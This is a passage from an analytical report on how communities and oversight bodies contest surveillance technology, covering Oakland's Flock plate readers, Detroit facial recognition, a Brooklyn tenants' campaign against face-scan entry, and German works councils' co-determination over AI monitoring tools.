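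On the outcome scale, the council put conditions on use. The opposition very probably caused this. The conditions address the sharing that opponents had complained about, Brown's vote changed after the amendments, and Janani Ramachandran, who called herself a sceptic, cited the safeguards when she voted yes. However, the records do not show how much the commission contributed compared with the speakers, the lawsuit or the news from other cities.

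The expansion has also been delayed, and nobody has explained why. Council approval only authorises city staff to sign a contract. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer said in August that police had confirmed they still had no signed contract, so the new cameras and private video feeds had not arrived. The reporter guessed that the existing plate readers were running under the city's agreement with the Highway Patrol, which lasts until 2027, and mentioned speculation that the city was waiting for the outcome of pending litigation. If so, the delay results from a lawsuit by a former commissioner who had failed to stop the expansion through the commission.

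If the guess about the Highway Patrol is right, it also shows a limit of local control. The ordinance applies to city agencies, so it gives the council no say over whether a state force installs its own cameras.

### What the 2026 reports show

Oakland's plate readers made 638,747,333 reads in 2025, or about 1.75 million a day. Police credited them with 162 arrests, or one for every 3.9 million reads. The arrests included 35 for robbery, 22 for carjacking and 19 for murder or manslaughter. Nearly all of the stored data must concern people who are not suspected of anything. The ratio doesn't show that the cameras are useless, since nobody looks at most of the images.

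Some of the police figures conflict. The report's summary attributes 174 vehicle recoveries to the cameras, but its table of offences adds up to 25. In December 2025 a police lieutenant told the council that the cameras had led to 98 arrests since July 2024, but the annual report gives 98 as the total for 2024 alone. By the end of 2025 the total was 260, so the council seems to have voted on an old figure that understated the number of arrests.

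The police also checked a random sample of 496 of their own searches and found a report or incident number in 98% of them and a type of crime in all of them. But the software makes officers fill in these fields before they can search, so the audit did not show whether the searches were justified. For example, an officer who wanted to track a former partner could enter the number of a real case.

Elsewhere in the report, the police said they knew of no violations or "potential violations" of the policy, although Hofer's lawsuit had alleged some violations five months earlier. They cited Flock's own statement of compliance as evidence that there had been no security breach. They sorted residents' objections under headings such as data sharing and a lack of safeguards. The coalition's demand to shut down the network does not appear among them, an omission of the kind Pandey and Saxena describe.

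The commission nevertheless voted 5–0 in June 2026 that the plate readers' benefits outweighed their costs and that civil liberties were safeguarded, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July. It also supported the revised policy and asked the police to report next year on whether the wider data sharing had worked. Turnover probably doesn't fully explain the change since October, because four of the five members who voted had been on the commission the previous November. The question had also changed, from live cameras and private video feeds in October to plate readers that were already running, under stricter sharing rules, in June.

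Even so, the June finding relied heavily on self-reporting by the police and Flock. The only item of business on the July agenda was a report on allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed Flock data in violation of state law. That month a council committee also had to consider whether the city should keep using each technology. Residents' comments in the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* overwhelmingly opposed Flock, though people who write to a committee are self-selected.

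### The police's case for the cameras

Oakland had 509 police officers in late 2025, while a study for the city recommended 877. The police argue that cameras help a department this short of staff to find suspects quickly and deter crime. In one of their examples, an armed robber had switched licence plates, and investigators used earlier Flock camera images to identify the car. The argument is plausible, since a witness's partial plate number or description of a car would often be of little use without a way to search camera images.

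Staff shortages also limit how the police use the cameras. The police have switched off alerts for stolen cars and plates because the system generates far more alerts than officers can answer.

It is harder to show that the cameras reduced crime. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Flock, cites police figures showing that homicides fell by 47%, carjackings by 66% and robberies by 53% compared with 2023, and attributes part of this to the cameras. The timing is consistent with that, since the cameras came into use in mid-2024. But homicide also fell sharply across the United States in those years, including in places that had not recently installed plate readers. A before-and-after comparison for one city cannot separate the cameras' effect from the national trend.

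The arrest figures have a similar problem because they come from outcomes that officers logged as successes, and some of those suspects would have been caught anyway. A better test would compare similar crimes in areas with and without cameras, or before and after each camera went up. The unsigned contract allows a rough test of the expansion. According to the Oakland Observer, the police had presented the additional cameras as absolutely necessary to keep reducing crime. If crime kept falling in 2026 without them, that argument would be weaker, but this would not affect the case for the existing plate readers.

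### Detroit's later start

Detroit police bought facial recognition software before the public debated it. The software compares a face in an image with a database of photographs. The city's Project Green Light, which began in 2016, sends live video from petrol stations, shops and other businesses to a police centre, and the businesses pay for the cameras. The police bought the software in 2017 and had been using it for about two years when the city's civilian Board of Police Commissioners adopted a policy for it in September 2019.

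When the contract came up for renewal in 2020, residents had strong evidence of harm. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams that January for a theft he did not commit, after the software wrongly matched his photograph. Opponents spoke at council hearings, but in September the council voted 6–3 to keep paying for the software. This counts as no change on the outcome scale. Tawana Petty, who had organised against the system for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted" (quoted in Pandey and Saxena).

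Detroit's city council passed a surveillance ordinance in 2021. It requires a public report, a hearing and council approval before the city acquires new surveillance technology, but an exception lets officials act first in an emergency. Such an exception is reasonable if it is narrow and the council reviews the decision soon afterwards, but the ordinance constrains officials much less if they can define the emergency themselves and keep the equipment.

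Petty and other opponents could not have used the ordinance in 2017 or 2020. One of the clearest limits on the software came instead from a lawsuit by Williams, which the police settled in 2024 by agreeing not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone.

### Oversight bodies in practice

Nobody seems to have counted how often police in American cities with such ordinances comply with them, or how often proposals fail, change or disappear. Oakland's minutes provide a small sample. In April and June 2026 the commission reviewed ten annual reports on surveillance and data systems, nine of them from the police. It gave nine favourable recommendations and approved the tenth, on a police search tool, after removing a request to change vendors and adding that any new vendor must follow the existing policy. It did not recommend stopping anything, and four reports passed without recorded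 discussion.

This might mean that the commission approves whatever departments propose, or that departments had dealt with its objections earlier, when they wrote the policies. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 2023 the commission supported changes to the policy on illegal-dumping cameras only if the city amended its data-sharing rules and chose a plate reader that complied with the ordinance, according to the City of Oakland's *OPW Illegal Dumping Camera Annual Surveillance Report & Amended Use Policy* (2023).

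Findings on compliance seem to depend on who does the checking. In Berkeley, a police audit found that all of the department's own users had followed the plate-reader policy and that 99.81% of outside agencies' searches had a permitted reason (City of Berkeley, 2025). At that rate, 600,000 searches would include 1,140 without a permitted reason. In San Diego, the civilian Privacy Advisory Board concluded that neither the police nor Flock was complying with the city's surveillance ordinance. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) advised the council in November to stop using plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report.

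San Diego's council did not move toward cancelling the contract until almost a year later. The board had put its objection on record early, but it needed politicians to act on it. Councilmember Stephen Whitburn came out against Flock in October 2026, which created an anti-Flock majority (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). Eight days later, a committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*).

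### Cities that dropped Flock

Oversight bodies were not the main reason several other cities left Flock or suspended its cameras. In Mountain View, California, the police themselves lost confidence in the company after discovering that it had switched on a nationwide search setting without telling them, which gave federal agencies access to local data. A second setting had allowed more than 250 Californian agencies to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief shut off all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later, according to Berkeley's police oversight board (City of Berkeley (2026)).

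Events in Los Angeles followed a similar order. The police announced in July 2026 that they had stopped working with Flock, and three days later the civilian police commission approved a suspension pending more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The vote therefore cannot have caused the police decision, though the commission may have applied pressure beforehand.

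Public pressure probably mattered more in Albany, a small city near Oakland. In September 2026 its council rejected a Motorola contract for fewer plate readers, days before the Flock contract ended. Albany thus gave up plate readers as well as Flock. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) connects the vote to concerns about surveillance and immigration. That same month, nearby Richmond was considering a $12 million contract with another plate-reader company, according to KQED's *Richmond Could Be the Latest Bay Area City to Leave Flock Safety* (2026). Changing vendors may fix a data-sharing problem, but it doesn't help residents who object to having their movements recorded at all.

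Other governments kept Flock despite similar objections. Alameda County, which includes Oakland, voted 3–2 to extend its contract in mid-2026 (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). Oklahoma City voted 5–3 to renew, even after its police had disclosed two cases of misuse by officers (Frank, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*, 2026). San Francisco's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, and the mayor and many other elected officials still defended the cameras in October (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

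## Brooklyn tenants and facial recognition at the front door

Surveillance ordinances like Oakland's bind city departments but not private landlords. When a Brooklyn landlord wanted to put facial recognition at the entrance to about 700 rent-stabilized flats, the tenants relied on an older rule about building services that required the landlord to get the state's permission. The landlord applied in July 2018 and gave up in November 2019, before the state had ruled. On the outcome scale, this is a withdrawal before use.

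### The plan for Atlantic Plaza Towers

Atlantic Plaza Towers has 718 flats in two buildings in Brownsville (Brooklyn Eagle, *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification*, 2019). One tenant, Icemae Downes, had lived there for more than 50 years. The tenants' lawyers said about 90% of the tenants were people of color and 80% were women (Legal Services NYC, *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application*, 2019). The owner, Nelson Management Group, had 11 developments and chose only this one for the new facial recognition system (Brooklyn Eagle, *Fighting facial recognition tech, new bill would mandate keys*, 2019).

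Tenants opened the doors with key fobs, which Robert Nelson, the company's president, wanted to replace with a facial recognition system called StoneLock. The landlord reasoned that the wrong people could get hold of lost fobs and that fobs were easy to copy, according to a New York Times story reposted as Pulse's *The landlord wants facial recognition in its rent-stabilized buildings. Why?* This is a weakness, since a fob admits whoever holds it. But the buildings already had a guard at the front desk and 24-hour cameras, and the tenants' lawyers said that Nelson had not identified any security problem.

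Many tenants suspected that the real aim was to attract richer people to a gentrifying area. They had firmer grounds to worry about how the landlord would use the system. They said the building manager regularly slipped photographs of them under their doors as evidence that they had broken rules, including by talking to neighbours about the facial recognition plan.

They also doubted that it would recognise them. A face scanner can fail to recognise a resident and lock them out, or mistake a stranger for a resident and let the stranger in. Suppose 1,500 people live in the towers and each comes home twice a day. If the scanner missed one face in a hundred, it would turn somebody away 30 times a day. The guard could let them in, so this would mostly be a nuisance, but it might keep happening to the same people. Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations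 on Facial Recognition*, cites a 2019 federal study in which many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify non-white people, especially Black women. The study doesn't show how StoneLock would have performed, and the tenants' lawyers called StoneLock untested.

### How the tenants organised

The tenants learned of the application in September or October 2018 from the state's housing agency, Homes and Community Renewal, rather than from Nelson. They had 20 days to respond, and the notices arrived erratically, amNewYork reported. Hundreds of tenants wrote to the agency to object and ask for more time, and their state assemblywoman and city council member backed the request.

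Tranae' Moran, one of the floor captains in the tenants' association, organised the two buildings with another tenant, Fabian Rogers. *Landlord Technologies of Gentrification*, by McElroy, Vergerio and Garcia-Salazar, describes a two-year campaign of meetings, alliances and media work. The account is sympathetic, as Moran and Rogers's organisation contributed to the report. The tenants, represented by Brooklyn Legal Services, filed an objection in January 2019, two months before Gothamist covered the story in *Brooklyn Landlord Wants To Install Facial Recognition Tech At Rent-Stabilized Complex* (2019).

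In February Nelson's company sent a security representative to explain the system. The tenants said the representative could not answer basic questions about the system's accuracy or who would have access to their data. On 1 May their lawyers filed a formal opposition for 134 residents (CityLab, 2019). Those residents came from at most 19% of the flats, though many more people had sent letters. Nobody seems to have polled the tenants, and most accounts of what they wanted come from opponents of the plan.

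The lawyers argued that the scanner would disturb tenants' privacy and change the terms of their leases, which the landlord had to renew on the same conditions. They also pointed out that the agency had approved key fobs only if the records contained no confidential personal information. Nelson had argued that a face scan was no different from a photograph.

The tenants' lawyer told CityLab that they would not be able to opt out. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *In Opposition of Facial Recognition Technology in Residential Buildings* argued that landlords should scan only people who had explicitly opted in. Letting each person choose is practical at a door because the landlord can leave the fob reader in place. But keeping the reader would defeat much of the landlord's stated purpose, since a stranger with a copied fob could still get in.

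### What the regulator could do

New York's rent rules let an owner change a building's services without changing the rent if the change is "not inconsistent with" the rent-stabilization law and code. The law firm Rosenberg & Estis notes that owners have often used this provision to replace doormen with cameras. A rent administrator at the agency decides first, a deputy commissioner hears appeals, and the losing side can then go to court.

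The tenants therefore had a right to be consulted but not to decide. They were still better off than Amsterdam's Participation Council. In Brooklyn, a third party with the power to refuse heard both sides, while the council had to take its objections to the city that was building the model.

Tenants often lose such cases. At 690 Riverside Drive, the agency approved a switch from metal keys to fobs with 13 conditions, and the tenants lost their appeal in 2020 (Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Replace Metal Keys with Electronic Key Fobs*). At 951 Carroll Street, the landlord changed the lock system before asking for permission. The agency approved the change anyway, partly because the old mechanical lock still worked while the agency was deciding (Landlord v. Tenant's *DHCR Approves Replacement of Metal Keys with Key Fob System*). Tenants in another building sued after the agency let their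 landlord replace part-time lobby attendants with video cameras, but an appeals court sided with the agency in 2018.

The agency was stricter about biometrics, which are body measurements such as fingerprints and face scans. In January 2018 it rejected an application from the owner of 144 East Broadway, a five-storey building in Chinatown, to install a fingerprint scanner. It upheld the rejection on 12 December 2019, finding that privacy concerns outweighed any added security in a building that already had fobs (Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can't Install Biometric Entry System in Rent-Stabilized Building*). The owner also hadn't shown any safeguards against misuse of the data or sharing it with third parties, according to The Habitat Group's *Think Twice Before Upgrading to Biometric Entry System*. At that time, the agency had never approved a biometric system through such an application.

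The penalty for skipping the application is fairly mild. If tenants complain and the agency finds that a service has got worse, it cancels one annual rent increase and freezes the rent until the landlord restores the service. For a flat at $1,200 a month whose last increase was 2%, the rent would fall by about $24 a month. Across 718 such flats, the landlord would lose roughly $17,000 a month, and the loss would grow with each further increase missed. That might deter a large landlord, but only if tenants know they can complain.

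### Why Nelson withdrew

Nelson announced the withdrawal in person, apparently on 19 November 2019, when he came unexpectedly to a town hall where tenants were meeting representatives of politicians who had proposed limits on facial recognition. In a statement that Gothamist quoted the next day, he said he appreciated "feedback from residents and stakeholders" but gave no more specific reason.

The objections very probably contributed. Nelson had kept the application open for 16 months, which suggests he meant to go ahead, and no account mentions a problem with the budget or the supplier. It is harder to say which part of the campaign mattered most.

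The permission procedure was probably essential. Because of it, the tenants learned of the plan while the fobs still worked, and Nelson could not install the scanners while they organised. Without it, they might have first heard about the system from a flier announcing the start date.

Tenants probably did not need press attention to win before the regulator. The agency first refused the fingerprint scanner in Chinatown in January 2018, more than a year before reporters took up the Brooklyn case. The Chinatown tenants had help from a nonprofit, Asian Americans for Equality, and had originally objected because they feared a rent increase. The agency would quite likely have refused Nelson too, but this was not guaranteed, since there was only one earlier refusal and it was still under appeal.

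Publicity and the pending bills may better explain why Nelson didn't wait for a ruling. Continuing would have meant more bad press for a system that the agency might refuse or legislators might ban. The setting of the announcement fits this explanation, but Nelson's lawyers may also have told him he would lose. In either case the tenants' lawyers mattered, because they turned many letters into an objection based on the agency's own earlier decisions.

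### Buildings where the scanners went in

Atlantic Plaza Towers is well known partly because the tenants won. Successful campaigns produce legal filings and interviews, but there is hardly any record of scanners that landlords install without opposition. New York has no register of these systems, so nobody can calculate how often tenants stop them. McElroy and colleagues examined four large affordable complexes in the city, including Atlantic Plaza Towers, and landlords had installed facial recognition in the other three. They chose the cases to illustrate a problem, so their sample can't be used to estimate a success rate.

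The closest comparison is Knickerbocker Village, a complex of nearly 1,600 affordable flats in Manhattan. Its tenants' association was experienced and had won a lawsuit to keep the complex in a state affordability programme. Even so, in 2013 management tried facial recognition in one 140-flat building, said it had received no complaints, and extended the system to the rest of the complex.

The owner never asked the state for permission. The agency has said that the owner did not need to, because the complex belongs to an older programme outside rent stabilization. Tenants later complained that the scanners failed on sunny and rainy days and that children had to be rescanned as they grew, though one tenant leader found the system convenient when it worked. It was still running in 2019.

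A good tenants' association was therefore not enough. But the missing procedure may not fully explain the difference from Brooklyn. The Manhattan scanners arrived five years earlier, when fewer people worried about facial recognition, and soon after a hurricane had left tenants without power and water for weeks. Many residents were elderly Chinese speakers, and meetings often needed a translator. Guerrero wrote in 2026 that Knickerbocker's owner had "backed down" when tenants resisted. This conflicts with the 2019 reports, unless the owner removed the system later. Management did say in 2019 that it would look at alternatives.

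A new building may have no tenants to object when facial recognition is installed. The Morris Avenue Apartments in the Bronx opened in 2017 with the system already in place. Some of its 182 flats are reserved for homeless people. Someone who needs an affordable flat can hardly turn one down because of the entry system.

Some complexes also have a stronger security reason to use facial recognition than Atlantic Plaza Towers did. The Bronx Times article *Facial recognition finds its match in once crime-plagued Bronx housing complex* describes cameras replacing police patrols after the police ended a programme that sent officers into private buildings. If asked, residents there might reasonably choose differently from the tenants in Brownsville.

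In an unregulated building, Nelson could have ordered the scanners without applying to an agency, and no agency would have notified the tenants or opened a file for their objections. The tenants could still have organised, gone to the press or sued over their leases, but without the right to renew that rent-stabilized tenants have, organisers would have had more reason to fear losing their homes. Guerrero found a 42-storey tower in Manhattan that advertised facial recognition as an effortless way in. Some tenants would choose such a building for that reason, and those who can afford to live elsewhere can in effect opt out.

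### City and federal rules since 2019

New York City passed the Tenant Data Privacy Act in April 2021. The act limits what data landlords may collect through keyless entry systems and how they may use it, but it allows them to collect biometrics, as Biometric Update's *Another hyper-focused biometric privacy law* explains. Landlords may record the times tenants enter, but only for security purposes. The act does not require a regulator to approve each new system.

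Landlords may also share the data if the law requires it. This has become more worrying for immigrants because federal immigration agents have subpoenaed landlords for tenant information, sometimes without legal justification, according to Associated Press reporting that Guerrero cites.

Proposals to ban facial recognition in residential buildings have repeatedly stalled. A city bill introduced in 2023 lapsed with 21 sponsors. Its successor lapsed at the end of the 2024–2025 session with 27, more than half of the council's 51 members (New York City Council, *NYC Council Introduction 425*, 2024). Council member Pierina Sanchez reintroduced it in January 2026, and a committee held a hearing on 2 March (West Side Spirit, *Council Push to Ban Biometric Data Collection by Stores, Landlords Underway*, 2026). The campaign coalition Ban the Scan still listed that bill and a proposed state ban for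 landlords as pending in November 2026. If the threat of a ban influenced Nelson in 2019, the ban was less likely to pass than it seemed.

Under federal rules, local housing agencies make most of these decisions. Thirteen cities had used federal grants to buy cameras capable of facial recognition for public housing, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Multifamily Dive, though seven did not intend to use that feature. In September 2023 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) advised agencies by letter to balance security against residents' privacy, but it did not explain how to manage the privacy risks or when to share data with the police.

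GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, included interviews with ten public housing agencies. All ten said facial recognition could improve safety and wanted more direction from HUD. Six did not know what counted as a tenant's consent. They asked, for example, whether putting up a sign was enough and what to do if a tenant refused.

HUD at first declined to write further guidance, to preserve local agencies' autonomy. By December 2025 it had agreed to define consent and permitted uses but gave no date, according to GAO. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would ban biometric recognition in certain federally assisted housing, starting one year after enactment (U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* (2025)). Yvette Clarke, a Brooklyn congresswoman, had proposed a similar ban in July 2019, while Nelson's application was still pending.

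## German works councils, whose agreement is required

In Germany, an employer who wants to use technology that can monitor staff needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the workplace's employees and separate from any trade union. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. French works councils have only a right to be consulted, and the Brooklyn landlord needed the state's permission for the scanners but not the tenants' agreement.

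### What needs the council's agreement

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives councils co-determination when an employer introduces or uses technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of staff. Parliament adopted this wording in the early 1970s, and the Federal Labour Court has since read it very broadly. As Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains, a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, reports that courts have applied the right to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet and a company's Facebook page.

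Most AI tools at work run under an employee's login and record what that person did and when, so they will usually need the works council's agreement, even if the employer bought them only to draft emails. An employer who goes ahead without it risks a court order to stop, though a Hamburg court refused to issue such an order over ChatGPT, which staff used through private accounts.

The Federal Labour Court regards this as a defensive right. It protects employees against monitoring but does not let the council choose the company's technology. For example, if an employer decides to record working time electronically, the council has a say in how the system records it.

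Three further provisions mention AI. Employers must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures, and consult it early enough for its objections to affect those plans. These duties apply even if the AI monitors nobody, but the employer may reject the council's opinion. The council must also approve any guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, and Freshfields, a law firm, notes that this requirement applies when AI helps to write them.

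The last of these provisions concerns outside experts. A council normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The employer pays, though the two sides still have to agree on details such as the fee.

### The conciliation committee

Either the employer or the works council can call on the conciliation committee if talks over a monitoring system fail. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. The labour court appoints the chair if they cannot agree. If one side refuses to take part, the chair and the remaining members can decide without it.

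The chair abstains from the first vote. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and vote a second time, and the chair votes too. They must consider the interests of both the business and the employees, and their ruling has the same force as an agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

The employer pays for the committee, including the chair's fee, which gives it a reason to settle early. The council also has a reason to settle, because the chair may side with the employer and leave the council with worse terms than the employer had offered. The committee is the council's only way to put pressure on the employer, since the Act forbids strikes and other industrial action between employers and councils.

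### One tool from plan to agreement

Suppose a company that repairs household appliances has 600 employees, 200 of whom answer customers' calls. It wants to introduce CallGuide, a fictional AI tool that transcribes calls, suggests answers, and scores each employee daily on speed and politeness. Managers plan to rank employees by score and pay the top quarter a bonus. They hope to start on 1 June.

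In February, while the managers are still comparing vendors, they inform the works council. The council asks which data CallGuide stores, who can see the scores and how the vendor tested them. It also hires an expert for five days at €1,200 a day, and the company pays the €6,000. The expert finds a problem that neither the managers nor the vendor had noticed. Employees on the complaints line get lower politeness scores than their colleagues, apparently because their callers are angrier.

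The two sides then negotiate a works agreement, a written contract between employer and council. By July they have settled everything except the individual scores.

| Term | Company's first proposal | Council's first demand | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Suggested answers, coaching, ranking and bonuses | Suggested answers only | Suggested answers and coaching |
| Individual scores | Supervisors see them | CallGuide produces none | Only the employee sees them; supervisors see averages for teams of eight or more |
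| Transcripts | Company keeps them for a year | Company deletes them after a week | Company deletes them after 30 days unless a complaint is open |
| Warnings and dismissals | Supervisors may take scores into account | No use of CallGuide data | No use of CallGuide data |
| Training | One hour online | Two paid days | One paid day, and half a day after major updates |
| New functions | Vendor can switch them on | Council must agree to each one | A joint group checks each one; any new monitoring needs the council's agreement |
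| Trial | None | Six months | Four months with 40 volunteers, then a joint review |

The company takes the dispute over scores to a conciliation committee, with two members from each side and a retired labour judge in the chair. The company's members argue that supervisors cannot coach people without knowing who needs help. The council's members reply that the scores are unfair to the complaints team. The first vote is 2–2. After more discussion, the judge proposes that employees see their own scores and decide whether to show them to a supervisor. The judge and the council's two members vote for this. The trial begins on 1 November, five months late.

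The resulting agreement applies directly to every employee. An employee could not give up the agreement's protections in return for a bonus from a manager unless the council agreed. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice. Because the committee has the power to decide this matter, the terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them, so the company can't remove the limits on scores by cancelling.

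On the outcome scale, the council has obtained a changed design, conditions on use and a delay, but the company still has CallGuide. A council that wanted no such software at all would have struggled to persuade the committee, because the employer has a legitimate interest in answering calls faster and measures milder than a ban can deal with most of the harm.

Deutsche Telekom's management and group works council signed a real agreement with similar terms, the "AI Manifesto", in October 2022 (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024, *Human-centered AI through employee participation*). Employees must know when they are dealing with a learning machine. AI may not monitor their performance or analyse their emotions, and only a human may make decisions with legal effects on them. Anyone affected by an AI system's conclusion can ask for a review. The council receives early information about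 data sources and risks, and can demand an extra check if it suspects a system is breaking the rules.

### Gaps in the right

Councils have co-determination over monitoring, which overlaps with data protection, but the Hesse regional labour court has held that they have no enforceable co-determination over data protection as such. In the CallGuide case, the committee could restrict what supervisors learn from transcripts, but it probably could not impose its own rules on how securely the vendor stores them. The company must obey data protection law anyway, and the council may check that it does, but neither gives the council power to bargain over data protection.

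In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that platform workers directed only by an app cannot elect a separate council where they work. Regional labour courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg had already taken this view, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations*. They reasoned that a workplace needs human managers on site to count as independent, and that instructions from an app are not enough. These workers may still be able to vote for a council at the office that manages their area. But under this rule, an employer who replaces local managers with software can also remove the basis for a local council, even though the works council law is meant to protect people from technical monitoring.

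A far larger group has the right to elect a council but has never done so. Employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they have to start the process themselves. In 2015, 41% of German employees worked in a place with a council. The share was 89% in workplaces with more than 500 employees and 9% in those with between five and 50. *German Companies Actively Thwart Works Councils as EU Pay Deadline Slips* (2026) reports that, according to a trade-union study, only 7% of firms have a council. The share of firms is much lower than the share of employees because most firms are small. Without a council, employees have only individual rights, such as a right to hear how new technology will change their jobs.

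An employer can also move work out of the council's reach. The appliance company could hire a call-centre contractor that has no council and uses CallGuide with the ranking switched on. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, conclude that negotiations over AI work better where laws, contracts or scarce skills make it hard for employers to move work elsewhere.

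Customers and job applicants have no vote in council elections, though AI tools may affect them as much as they affect employees. CallGuide records the callers too, and nobody on the committee represents them. Applicants get some indirect protection because the council must approve hiring guidelines. But a council answers to current employees and may prefer rules that favour internal candidates. In a 2025 survey, about 11% of companies used AI to screen applications or were piloting it.

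### How councils use their rights

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) is the best source on what councils do in practice. It is based on telephone interviews with managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. All the companies had a works council, and the interviewers also spoke to a council member at 224 of them in 2024 and 233 in 2025. The sample leaves out companies with fewer than 50 employees and overrepresents large ones, so its councils are probably stronger than average.

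In 2025, 53% of the council members said their council was involved when the company introduced new technology, and 35% said it had a part in planning. About half reported cooperation with management. The other half reported no involvement in planning, introducing or overseeing technology, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack write that such councils must repeatedly fight even for their legal rights. This suggests that a consent right can go unused, and that many councils become involved after the most important choices have been made. It doesn't prove that the employers were breaking the law, since the question was about new technology in general and not all of it needs the council's agreement.

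Written agreements on AI are still uncommon, though their number is rising fast. Four surveyed companies had one in 2024 and 31 did in 2025, about 13% of those where a council member answered. Some of the rise could have come from a different mix of companies, but the number also rose from two to 12 among companies that took part in both years. In 2025, 62% of all the companies surveyed were using at least one AI application in regular operation. Many of them must have been relying on general IT agreements or had no agreement that applied.

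Councils also lack knowledge. In 2025, 37% of council members at companies using AI said management had told them enough to understand it, up from 25% a year earlier. Only 17% of councils had used their right to an outside expert. One reason may be disputes over what counts as AI, which 28% reported, because a council can get an expert more easily if a system counts as AI. According to Haipeter and colleagues, Siemens wanted to count only self-learning systems. HIIG's *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level* reports that the people who run an AI project are often abroad and do not know German co-determination.

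There is little evidence in the survey that councils often stop AI. Some companies dropped applications after a pilot, including 40 companies in IT and 21 in human resources, but Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to excessive expectations and benefits that never appeared. Council members were not generally hostile to AI, and about 62% of them thought it raised productivity, compared with 76% of managers. They were somewhat more likely than managers to expect AI to make individual performance more visible, the effect that section 87 lets them limit.

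Case studies support this. Haipeter and colleagues review earlier research and find that most councils respond to employers' plans by seeking protection, and seldom try to design the technology themselves. In logistics and manufacturing, for example, councils negotiated limits on using data from wearable devices to check performance, and in return accepted that the devices would make work more efficient. A project by the metalworkers' union gave councils up to ten workshops each with outside consultants. It involved nearly 100 companies and produced about 20 agreements, mainly on the council's right to take part in later projects.

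Deutsche Telekom is an exception, and it has unusual advantages. Nearly 80% of its staff belong to a union, and the group works council has its own IT committee. Haipeter and colleagues interviewed members of this council and studied its agreements, so their evidence shows more about what a strong council got in writing than about what happened to particular tools. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares councils' attempts to influence AI tools at three German information and communications technology companies. This comparison can help explain how a council gains influence, but not how common such influence is, and managers and works councils in this industry may know more about AI than those in most others.

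### Evidence from robots

None of this shows what would have happened without a council. The best quantitative evidence on this concerns industrial robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They linked a survey of plants to administrative records on employees, so they could follow people who left. The main sample has 17,721 production workers who had been with their employer for at least two years, in 718 plants.

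Comparing plants with and without councils directly would mislead, because plants with councils tend to be larger, more productive and better paying. Findeisen and colleagues therefore paired each worker in a robot-adopting plant with a similar worker in a plant without robots. Both plants in a pair were in the same industry, and either both had a council or neither did. The method then takes three differences. It measures how each worker's situation changed after the robots arrived, compares that change within each pair, and finally compares the result between plants with and without councils:

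Council effect = (robot effect in plants with a council) − (robot effect in plants without one)

As a simplified example, suppose that 88% of workers in plants without robots are still with their employer after three years. In plants that adopt robots, suppose the figure is 92% where there is a council and 88% where there is none. The robot effect is then 4 percentage points with a council and 0 without one. The council effect is the difference, 4 points, which means 40 more people staying out of every 1,000 workers.

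At plants with a works council, workers whose plant adopted robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than their counterparts. There was no such effect at plants without a council. The difference appeared mainly where employers could easily find new staff. Where labour was scarce, companies had their own reasons to keep people, and councils made little difference. Workers aged 55 and over gained most, because those who lost a job had trouble finding another. A council raised these older workers' chance of being employed at any company by about 2 percentage points.

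Councils had no effect on the average production worker's wages. But for people in routine manual jobs, which robots can most easily take over, wages were about 3.5% higher than they would otherwise have been. After robots arrived, these workers' pay stayed roughly level in plants with a council and fell in plants without one.

Productivity also developed better in plants with councils. Before the plants adopted robots, value added per worker was about 12% higher than in similar plants without councils, and afterwards it was about 30% higher. The 12% estimate is so imprecise that the early gap could be due to chance, and we can't say how much the gap grew. During adoption, the share of staff in training was 14.5 percentage points higher in plants with councils, up from a gap of about 5 points. Plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots, and they bought a larger share of the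 big robots that work behind safety fences.

The findings on productivity, training and types of robot are based on only 171 to 266 observations each, which can include several from the same plant. Findeisen and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are descriptive. Better-managed companies may both tolerate councils and get more out of robots. The findings on jobs and wages are stronger, but they assume that workers in plants with and without councils would have followed similar paths if there had been no robots. The results remained after the researchers accounted for plant size and for investment in buildings and computers.

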